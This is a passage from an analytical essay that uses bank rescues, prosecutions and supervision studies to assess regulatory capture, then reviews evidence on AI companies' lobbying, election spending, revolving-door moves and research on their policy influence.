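By March 2023, Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had been losing deposits for months after a series of scandals and losses. It still met its capital requirements. The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, had prepared a resolution, but over a weekend that month the government arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government also guaranteed 100 billion francs of central bank loans and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Finance Minister Karin Keller-Sutter later argued that resolution would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

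The outcome supports Hellwig on the central point, because officials chose a rescue even though the capital, the plan and the legal powers were all in place. Switzerland also had a huge banking sector and low public debt, the two features that the FSB had linked to a larger funding advantage.

But the rescue was much harsher on investors than most of those in 2008. Shareholders lost most of their remaining money, and FINMA cancelled about 16 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a type of debt designed to absorb losses. UBS gave up the government's guarantees within five months, and taxpayers lost nothing. The rescue most clearly benefited holders of the bonds intended for a bail-in, who also lost nothing. Investors had not been sure these bondholders would be spared, since the price of insuring Credit Suisse's debt had soared in the days before the rescue. The reforms seem to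 have reduced what a rescue covers more than they reduced authorities' willingness to carry one out.

The merger also removed Switzerland's usual option for a failing bank, which was to sell it to a larger domestic bank. The government had that option in 2023, but UBS now has assets worth nearly twice the country's annual output, and no Swiss bank could buy it.

### What Switzerland and the United States did next

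The Credit Suisse crisis exposed a weakness in the rules on foreign subsidiaries, which required a Swiss parent bank to back only part of their value with capital. During the crisis, Credit Suisse could not sell certain businesses because doing so would have left the parent below its own capital requirement, according to the government's account in FX News Group's *Swiss Federal Council draws lessons from Credit Suisse crisis*.

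A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a subsidiary has a value of V in the parent's accounts, the parent must hold capital equal to a share f of that value, and it sells the subsidiary at a loss of L. The sale frees the capital behind the subsidiary but uses up some to cover the loss, so the parent's spare capital changes by:

ΔK = fV − L

If the subsidiary is valued at $100 billion and sells for $40 billion, the loss is $60 billion. With 50% backing, the sale reduces the parent's spare capital by $10 billion just when it needs capital, while with 90% backing it adds $30 billion. With full backing, a sale can never reduce the parent's spare capital, even if the subsidiary proves worthless.

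In April 2026 the Swiss government sent parliament a bill requiring full backing with CET1, the safest kind of capital (Swiss Federal Council, *Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026). The Swiss National Bank (2026) welcomed the proposal as proportionate. FINMA (2026) also supported it and asked for stronger powers to intervene before a crisis. UBS (2026) called the government's proposals "extreme".

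Parliament's first moves favored the bank. In May a committee of the upper house discussed many changes, all of which would have reduced the burden on UBS, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *UBS Capital Debate in Parliament Puts Bill on Easing Track*. On September 1 the committee proposed letting UBS meet half of the requirement with AT1 bonds, as Kaesebier reports in *Swiss finance minister criticises parliamentary step to soften UBS rules*. These bonds are cheaper for a bank than CET1 but help only once authorities cancel them or turn them into shares. Authorities cancelled Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds on the bank's final weekend. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the cancellation had been unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

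The upper house then rejected the committee's plan. On September 23 it voted down full capital backing for foreign subsidiaries by 23 to 22 and chose 90% by 29 to 16, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). Bilanz's *Diese Folgen hat der UBS-Entscheid für die Schweiz* (2026) described parliament as defying the bank's lobbying, at some risk to Swiss competitiveness. UBS expects the 90% rule to require about $16 billion of extra capital. The government had estimated that its own version would require $20 billion. UBS had estimated $13 billion for the committee's plan, which it could have met entirely with AT1 bonds.

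A week after the vote, the investment firm Artisan Partners urged UBS to leave Switzerland. UBS had discussed moving, for example by merging with a foreign bank, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026). On November 24, a committee of the lower house nevertheless backed the 90% rule by 13 votes to 12, and the full house was due to vote in December. The same committee asked the government to study a different way of valuing foreign subsidiaries, which could still reduce the capital UBS needs.

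By the definition of capture used for AI policy, the evidence is mixed. UBS may have helped lower the requirement from 100% to 90%, and opponents of full backing publicly cited competitiveness, a reason some of them surely believed. But the bank didn't get the version it preferred, even though it was the only Swiss bank of its kind and could threaten to move. The recent experience of a rescue probably worked against it, as did the possibility of a referendum, which the Social Democrats had hinted they might seek if parliament weakened the rules. UBS's threat also had an unusual weakness, because Switzerland would lose jobs and tax revenue if the bank left, but Swiss taxpayers would no longer risk having to rescue it.

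American regulators have moved toward looser rules. In 2023 they proposed raising capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19%. Banks campaigned against the plan, partly through television advertisements, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a 9% increase instead, which never took effect. In November 2025 regulators relaxed the leverage requirement, which sets capital against a bank's total assets regardless of their risk, starting in April 2026. They argued that the old rule discouraged banks from trading government bonds, a safe and useful activity. The change lowered required capital by less than 2% for the largest banking groups as a whole, but by more than a quarter for the banks inside them. The argument about government bonds has merit, so the retreat does not prove capture, but none of the largest American banks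 had recently come close to collapse.

### Whether supervisors watch the largest banks more closely

Capital rules apply automatically, but supervision depends on how much time examiners spend at a bank and what they do when they find a problem. The economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied examiners' time in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), using records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their hours.

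Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that supervisors spent more time on the top-ranked banks by size in a Federal Reserve district, even after accounting for size, complexity and risk. They used rank within a district because large banks differ from small ones in so many ways that comparing the two would reveal little about supervision itself. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, whose borders date from 1914, and each district's reserve bank supervises the institutions based there. A bank's rank therefore depends partly on where it is based, and one of the largest banks in the Kansas City district may be almost identical to a bank far down the list in New York.

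These banks also had safer loans and steadier earnings than similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts, and they suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. Matching similar banks removes the most obvious differences between the two groups, but it is harder to rule out that a bank that dominates its region has less need to take risks.

This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis that a few prominent firms are easier to oversee. When a bank ranked near the top of its district by size, supervisors gave it more time, and it took less risk without visible harm to its business. But the evidence doesn't extend to the very largest banks. No bank as large as JPMorgan Chase ranks lower in another district, so this comparison can't be made for it. The evidence also comes from an agency that had examined loans for decades and knew how to recognize bad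 ones.

Extra attention is less useful if examiners are reluctant to act on what they find. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared how strict state and federal supervisors were with the same bank. The two take turns examining many state-licensed American banks, on a schedule set in advance. They apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (close to failure). If a rating changes whenever the agencies switch, the bank's condition is unlikely to be the reason.

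Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks and found none. State examiners gave more weight to the condition of the local economy, and some also had fewer resources. An official who fears that a tough rating will reduce lending in a struggling town may be trying to serve the public, but the bank benefits just as it would from a favor. Most of these banks were small, so the result shows that a firm needn't be large to get lenient treatment from a government that depends on it.

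AI developers might get similar leniency from the state or country where they are based. A second examiner from elsewhere would help reveal it, as European regulators did by grounding the 737 MAX before the FAA did. But Agarwal and colleagues needed thousands of examinations to detect this leniency in banking, far more than four AI developers could supply.

Lobbying may affect what happens after an examination. Thomas Lambert's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019) found that American regulators were about 45% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied. These banks were also riskier and performed worse than the others, which is evidence against the innocent explanations that lobbying gives regulators useful information or that well-run banks are the ones that lobby.

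That makes capture more plausible, but Lambert could not randomly assign banks to lobby, so he used statistical methods to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between the banks. These methods rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Supervisors may also settle problems privately with banks that have good lawyers and Washington offices, which could explain some of the difference in formal enforcement. Even so, the riskier banks were treated more leniently, when a regulator acting only on risk should have been stricter with them.

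### Silicon Valley Bank and the gap below the top

Lenient rules also benefit some banks below the very largest. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it was about the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, with $209 billion in assets. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to pull their money out. They withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day.

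Silicon Valley Bank had gained from looser rules. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress in 2015 to raise the size at which stricter rules apply automatically, then $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 but let regulators apply some of the rules to smaller banks. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed many requirements for banks between the old and new thresholds. Under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to meet a stricter test of whether it could survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve later calculated that in December 2022 the bank would have been about 9% short of the cash and easily sold assets that test required.

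Supervision was also weak. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Barr, found that supervisors had not recognized how serious the bank's problems were and had not acted forcefully on those they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Critics thought the review blamed the 2018 law too much and the supervisors and the bank's managers too little. Both explanations fit the facts, and the review concluded that the looser rules had also encouraged less assertive supervision.

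The bank's growth made things worse. Its assets tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, but it moved to a stricter supervisory program only in 2021. A bank can therefore become one of the largest in its district before its supervisors adjust, and the attention that Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser measured can come too late. Similarly, an AI rule that applies only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power could apply to a fast-growing developer too late.

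The bank was only mid-sized, but the government still protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared runs on other banks. Shareholders lost everything, and other banks paid for the losses through a special charge. Creditors' chance of being rescued depends partly on how nervous markets are when a bank fails, which regulators cannot know when they draw up a list of important banks.

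### Why prosecutors did not charge HSBC

Supervisors usually deal with banks in private. The standard example of a public decision not to punish one is HSBC, a British bank that was among the world's largest. In December 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to maintain proper controls against money laundering. Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank, which had also broken American sanctions.

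HSBC paid $1.92 billion, roughly five weeks of its pre-tax profit that year. The Justice Department used a deferred prosecution agreement instead of seeking a conviction. Under such an agreement, the department files charges but drops them later if the company keeps its promises. HSBC accepted an outside monitor for five years, and the department dropped the charges in December 2017.

A conviction could have hurt HSBC far more than the fine, because American regulators would have had to consider withdrawing the license it needed to handle dollar payments for customers around the world. In 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published internal records showing that the Justice Department's leaders had overruled its money-laundering specialists, who had recommended prosecution. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had also warned American officials that prosecuting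 the bank could endanger financial stability.

Like the House staff who investigated Boeing, these investigators had political reasons to criticize the administration. But Attorney General Eric Holder had already told the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2013 that some banks had become "so large that it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because prosecution could damage the national or even the world economy. Two months later, he told a House committee that no bank was too big to prosecute.

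The HSBC decision is strong evidence of the commitment problem, in which the threat of a penalty loses credibility because imposing it would hurt the public. It is weaker evidence of capture, because HSBC didn't need to bribe or persuade anyone if officials sincerely feared a crisis. It is hard to know whether that fear was reasonable, because nobody tested it and both the bank and the British government had an interest in encouraging it.

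In 2012 the Manhattan district attorney indicted a much smaller bank, the family-owned Abacus Federal Savings Bank in New York's Chinatown, for mortgage fraud. A jury acquitted it in 2015. Critics often contrast this case with HSBC's. The contrast is suggestive, but the prosecutors, offenses and laws were all different, so it can't show how the Justice Department would have treated a small bank that had done what HSBC did.

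Prosecutors later found ways to convict large banks without destroying them. Credit Suisse and the French bank BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty in 2014, and BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion. Before the pleas, prosecutors checked with regulators that the banks would keep their licenses. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, the offense that prosecutors had been most reluctant to pursue against HSBC. It paid about $3 billion and accepted a limit on the size of its American retail business.

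Limits on growth may be the most useful of these penalties. The Federal Reserve imposed one on Wells Fargo in 2018, after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and kept it in place until June 2025. Customers could keep using the bank while it lost years of growth. The FAA's limit on 737 MAX production worked in much the same way.

### Arthur Andersen, KPMG and the cost of losing one more firm

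The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen helps explain prosecutors' caution over HSBC. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Andersen for obstructing justice, because its employees had destroyed documents about the failed energy company Enron. Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited nearly all large American companies. A jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies in August. The firm had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, few of whom had anything to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

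That summer, the Justice Department had to decide whether to indict KPMG, one of the four survivors. KPMG had sold tax shelters that generated at least $11 billion of false losses for wealthy clients. It admitted wrongdoing, paid $456 million and received a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged several of its former partners and employees.

KPMG's American firm was not especially large, with yearly revenue of between $4 billion and $5 billion. Its failure would have left clients with very few alternatives, though it would not have frozen payments or wiped out anyone's savings. According to the Government Accountability Office, the four firms audited companies that made 99% of all sales by American public companies. An auditor also has to be independent, so a company that used two of the other three firms for consulting might have had only one left, and that firm might already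 audit its main competitor.

Andersen's collapse made KPMG safer from prosecution. It reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four, so another indictment could leave three, and officials who had just watched one firm collapse could no longer treat that as a remote possibility. Switzerland similarly made its next troubled bank harder to deal with when it rescued Credit Suisse by merging it with UBS.

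But the Justice Department may have drawn too strong a lesson from Andersen's collapse. Clients had begun leaving before the indictment because Enron had ruined the firm's reputation, which an auditor depends on. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked at convictions of publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2010 and found none that had failed because of a conviction. His finding suggests that officials should ask for evidence when a company says that a charge would destroy it. It doesn't prove that KPMG would have survived a conviction, because prosecutors may have chosen to convict only companies that could.

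A frontier developer could be in KPMG's position even if it were small compared with banks or technology companies. But customers can generally change AI models faster than a company can change auditors, so the threat of suspension is somewhat more credible for a developer than it was for KPMG.

### What could do the work of capital at an AI developer

Bank supervisors can prepare for failure because the main danger is a financial loss. They can measure a bank's capital, require more of it in advance and step in if that capital shrinks. If the bank still fails, authorities can cancel debts over a weekend and let customers use their accounts on Monday. Officials had a plan to do this for Credit Suisse but decided not to use it.

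An AI developer that ran out of money would raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Customers would need its models to keep running while an administrator looked for a buyer, and someone would have to pay for the computing power. Hellwig's objection about funding applies here too, and a plan that ignored it would be of little use. A regulator could ask developers to set aside enough money for several months of operation, or to arrange in advance for a cloud company to keep serving their models.

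Capital would do much less about a dangerous AI model. It could help compensate victims, but it couldn't retrieve a stolen model or stop an ongoing attack that used it. Bank capital also absorbs losses from any cause, from bad mortgages to fraud, while a technical safeguard against one misuse of an AI model may do nothing about another. Regulators set capital requirements using long records of bad loans. They have no comparable record of AI catastrophes for judging how much protection is enough, and it is unclear what they would measure in place of a capital ratio.

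Resolution planning may carry over to AI better than capital requirements, especially for making penalties credible. A developer and its most important customers could agree in advance which services would continue during a suspension, perhaps on an older model or a competitor's. Regulators could then rehearse the change, for instance by having a hospital system run on the substitute for a day. The developer would find it harder to argue later that suspension was impossible if the rehearsal had succeeded. Officials could also learn from a failed rehearsal which customers needed another supplier before they threatened a suspension.

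## What disclosures, interviews and coded news show about AI companies' influence

Evidence about AI companies is newer and more limited than that about Boeing or the banks. American law makes companies report what they spend on lobbying, and political groups must report most of what they spend on federal elections. Researchers have also interviewed experts, coded news stories and analyzed hearings. Nearly all of this evidence is about attempts at influence, and little of it shows whether those attempts succeeded.

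### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

These totals are probably too high. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports the companies' own second-quarter figures as $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Those add up to $4.4 million, but Project On Government Oversight's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same quarter. For the third quarter, 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) puts the three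 companies' total at nearly $6 million. The most likely explanation is double counting. A company's own report should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, but those firms also file reports. Both sets of figures show a steep rise, so the trend is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

The older technology companies spend far more on lobbying. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's owner, Alphabet, $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was still ahead in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million. But Meta also lobbies on privacy and children's online safety, and it doesn't have to disclose how much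 it spends on each subject.

Estimates of spending on AI lobbying alone have a similar problem. Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million in payments to lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported another $53 million for the first three months of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. Some of the growth is relabeling, such as by defense contractors that now mention AI when they lobby for programs they were already promoting, including unmanned vessels (Truthout, *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*).

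The AI industry's opponents also lobby on AI. The music industry's trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and by Bloomberg Government's count, a society of songwriters and publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Oprysko found that over 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time to work on AI in early 2026. Olson's theory correctly predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each pay for their own lobbying, but the newcomers show that an organization doesn't need a large share of the industry to think a lobbyist is worth the money.

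Even the leading companies want different things. In early 2026, OpenAI's lobbyists discussed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing, while Anthropic's listed national security and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nvidia also lobbied on export controls, but it sells chips abroad, while Anthropic competes with foreign developers who want those chips. Because Nvidia's and Anthropic's interests conflict on this subject, adding their spending together wrongly treats them as allies.

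In the European Union, companies declare their yearly lobbying costs in a public register. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's entries. The total was €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta alone declared €10 million. The companies estimate these costs themselves, and the register doesn't separate AI from other subjects, so the EU's competition and content rules could explain as much of the increase as the AI Act does.

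### Campaign money and the races it targeted

In the United States, companies and their executives can also give unlimited amounts to super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

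Most of the money came through two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

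The largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent almost twice as much, about $15 million, to support him. The two sums made up close to 30% of all AI super PAC spending in the cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a clear opponent of AI regulation in his place.

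In November, Leading the Future also lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans in close races lost, regardless of which AI network supported them. But Democrats won control of Congress that night, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so many of these candidates might have lost anyway.

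Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

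A count of losses can also mislead. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. However, three races that Fairshake lost account for $58.6 million of crypto money, so this tally mostly reflects crypto spending.

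A super PAC can also influence politicians who never face its advertisements. White attributes much of the crypto groups' power in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. Spending $8.1 million against a state legislator who wrote an AI law could frighten other legislators in the same way. Election results wouldn't show this effect, and the clearest sign of it would be bills that legislators decide not to introduce. The November results probably weakened the threat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups had changed tactics after a backlash in both parties.

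On the same day, voters without much money behind them rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Olson expected a small industry to have less influence over issues on which many people are already organized. Data centers are such an issue, since people can see them and they may raise electricity bills. Rules about how developers test their models probably attract much less attention.

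### Why companies spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics if government favors are worth so much. His question applies even more strongly to AI companies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if Anthropic had paid the entire $7.5 million that Project On Government Oversight attributes to three companies, it would have spent 0.04% of that revenue on lobbying.

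Campaign money is a larger share of the industry's revenue, but still a small one. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few of their executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. That is about 0.4% of the $41 billion that the American AI market generated in 2025.

Political money may buy little influence. In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, contributions had no significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics. But their review predates super PACs, and companies might want to influence more than votes in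 Congress.

Companies may also spend little because a little lobbying gets them a lot of influence and more would add almost nothing. Suppose a rule would cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, currently about $680 million a year. At its second-quarter rate, the company spends about $8 million a year on lobbying, which would pay for itself if it cut the rule's chance of passing by just over one percentage point. Doubling the budget would be worthwhile if it cut the chance by another two points. If the company stops at $8 million, it may have found that more lobbyists would get no meetings that its current ones couldn't.

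Free riding is a weaker explanation for AI than for most industries, because only a few developers would share the gains. A better explanation may be that these companies can offer officials other things they want, namely information about new models, early access to them, and investment in data centers. Companies can provide all of these without reporting them as lobbying.

### What the disclosures leave out

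American law requires people to register as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time on lobbying for a client over three months. A chief executive who has dinner with the president usually doesn't have to register. The quarterly reports list the subjects, bills and agencies a company lobbied on or contacted, but not which officials it met or whether it supported or opposed a bill. In the third quarter of 2025, AI companies visited the White House and the Commerce, Defense and Justice departments, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), but the filings don't show what they asked for.

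The federal reports also exclude grants to universities and think tanks, and lobbying of state governments, which have passed much of America's AI legislation. Some political groups can keep their donors secret. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) notes that companies can present a meeting as technical education, which academics have said gives AI lobbyists an advantage over public-interest groups.

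The published totals measure such different things that they can't be added together:

| Total | What it includes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million, third quarter of 2026 (Project On Government Oversight) | Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Probably counts some payments twice |
| Over $105 million, 2025 (Sludge) | Federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies | Covers every subject, including taxes and privacy |
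| Almost $130 million, 2025 (Bloomberg Government) | Payments to lobbyists for work related to AI | Includes the industry's opponents and relabeled work |
| $79 million, 2026 elections (Stan) | Spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate seats | Leaves out state elections and money kept in reserve |
| Over $180 million, 2026 elections (Campaign Legal Center) | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups | Includes money the groups have not spent |

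Lobbying spending could also rise while influence falls, because a company that expects to lose might hire more lobbyists. According to the Project On Government Oversight, members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills this session. The public has also turned against data centers.

### Moves between companies and government

Several people have moved between the AI industry and the US government. Michael Kratsios was chief technology officer of the United States in Donald Trump's first administration, then an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing AI models, and joined Anthropic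 in 2025.

British officials have made similar moves. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. George Osborne, who had warned American officials against prosecuting HSBC, joined OpenAI that December. In the other direction, Britain's AI Security Institute recruited senior staff who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

None of these moves is evidence that anyone did a company a favor. Tabakovic and Wollmann could test for favors because patent examiners make so many recorded decisions. Kelly's institute tested models under voluntary agreements and had no power to penalize a developer, so there is no comparable set of strict and lenient decisions. Recruiting from industry gives a small agency expertise it would otherwise struggle to get, though the recruits may bring the industry's outlook.

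A list of well-known people also can't show how common moves from government to AI companies are. Estimating that would require data on the later jobs of everyone who had worked on AI in the relevant agencies, including those who went to universities or stayed in government. Even then, the number of senior officials would be small. It would be more useful to check whether evaluators who later joined an AI company had rated its model more favorably than their colleagues had.

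### What experts said in early 2024

Because so much influence is exerted in private, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who watch policymaking closely. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Most of the interviewees were academics or worked at think tanks or advocacy groups. Only two were current or former congressional staff, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and opinions.

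The interviewees saw a table of ways in which companies might influence policy and could add others. They then said which were most relevant to AI:

| Form of influence | What it involves | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part in policymaking directly, for example through lobbying | 13 |
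| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers on whom officials rely | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing the journalists whom officials and voters read | 7 |

Donations and the revolving door were not among the six most common answers. Timing may partly explain this, since Leading the Future didn't exist until August 2025. The interviewees' jobs may also have played a part, because think tank researchers regularly see reports and conferences but are rarely present when a donor calls a senator.

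The interviews are good evidence that informed outsiders of different kinds had noticed agenda-setting. They are much weaker evidence about which form of influence matters most, because an interviewee who mentioned a form might have thought it powerful or merely common. The sample also wasn't random, and the table's counts for academic capture and information management differ by only one interview.

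Most of the interviewees feared weak rules, but most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. At the time, the United States had hardly any binding rules for these systems. The interviewees gave their opinions almost three years ago, so those opinions can't show whether later decisions were captured.

### Capture patterns in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a less optimistic view in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles came from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances of these patterns, about 2.5 per article.

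The two most common groups of patterns were "narrative capture", especially claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. Birhane and colleagues also found lobbying, retaliation against critics, and former policymakers who later worked for or advised AI companies.

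Much of this would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. An executive who says that regulation stifles innovation is trying to persuade people, and may be right about a particular rule, but if officials ignore the executive, policy hasn't changed. A company that breaks copyright law may harm the public without influencing any policymaker. The 249 instances are therefore best read as a catalog of what companies reportedly do, which is useful to anyone designing rules on lobbying or conflicts of interest.

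The count can't show how often these methods work. The same 100 articles might have appeared whether companies tried to influence policy around these events 300 times or 3,000 times, because journalists have little reason to report a request that an official quietly refused. Coders who look only for signs of capture won't record failed requests either. Whatever companies gained or lost in the details, the negotiations over the AI Act ended with a law that put new duties on developers.

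The articles also cover major negotiations and summits, when companies lobby hardest, so they probably show influence at its most intense. Some patterns may appear often because they are the easiest to report. A reporter can quote a speech about red tape but may never learn about a private call. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers acknowledges that they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

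To estimate how often companies get what they ask for, researchers would need to start with a list of requests and check the outcome of each, including those that were refused. Published consultation responses and leaked drafts make this possible for some laws.

### Who testifies and who supplies evidence

Two other studies examine what officials heard. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by background, finding that they came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and looked for recurring themes in 15 hours of testimony. In Leach's reading, participants used shared stories about progress to favor certain kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as unworkable or even anti-American.

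This is direct evidence about access, because senators chose these witnesses. It fits the interviewees' concern about agenda-setting, since a proposal that no witness raises may never get serious attention. But a background in the industry doesn't determine what a witness will say. At the final hearing, on insiders' perspectives, former OpenAI staff criticized the company. In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a license. The proposal could show independence, because it would regulate the industry, or influence, because OpenAI's Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing.

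The study covers a single subcommittee and has no comparison group. A researcher could compare these hearings with others on similar subjects that had fewer industry witnesses, to see whether senators later asked different questions or proposed different bills.

Only people invited by senators can testify at hearings, but anyone can respond when a federal agency asks for comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 such requests about AI from 10 agencies. They chose requests that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The requests drew 13,698 comments, and the researchers kept 2,664 after removing PDFs shorter than two pages, duplicates from organized campaigns, and files without usable text. They then used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

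The results are evidence against a common account of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. All kinds of commenters cited their own work, though a small group of organizations accounted for over half of these citations. Tran and colleagues find little sign that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

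The study's citation counts miss much of what developers know and regulators don't. A developer can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and that may be what an agency most needs and can't get elsewhere. A professor's 30 references might add nothing that officials didn't already know. Holding length constant also hides any advantage that businesses gain by writing more.

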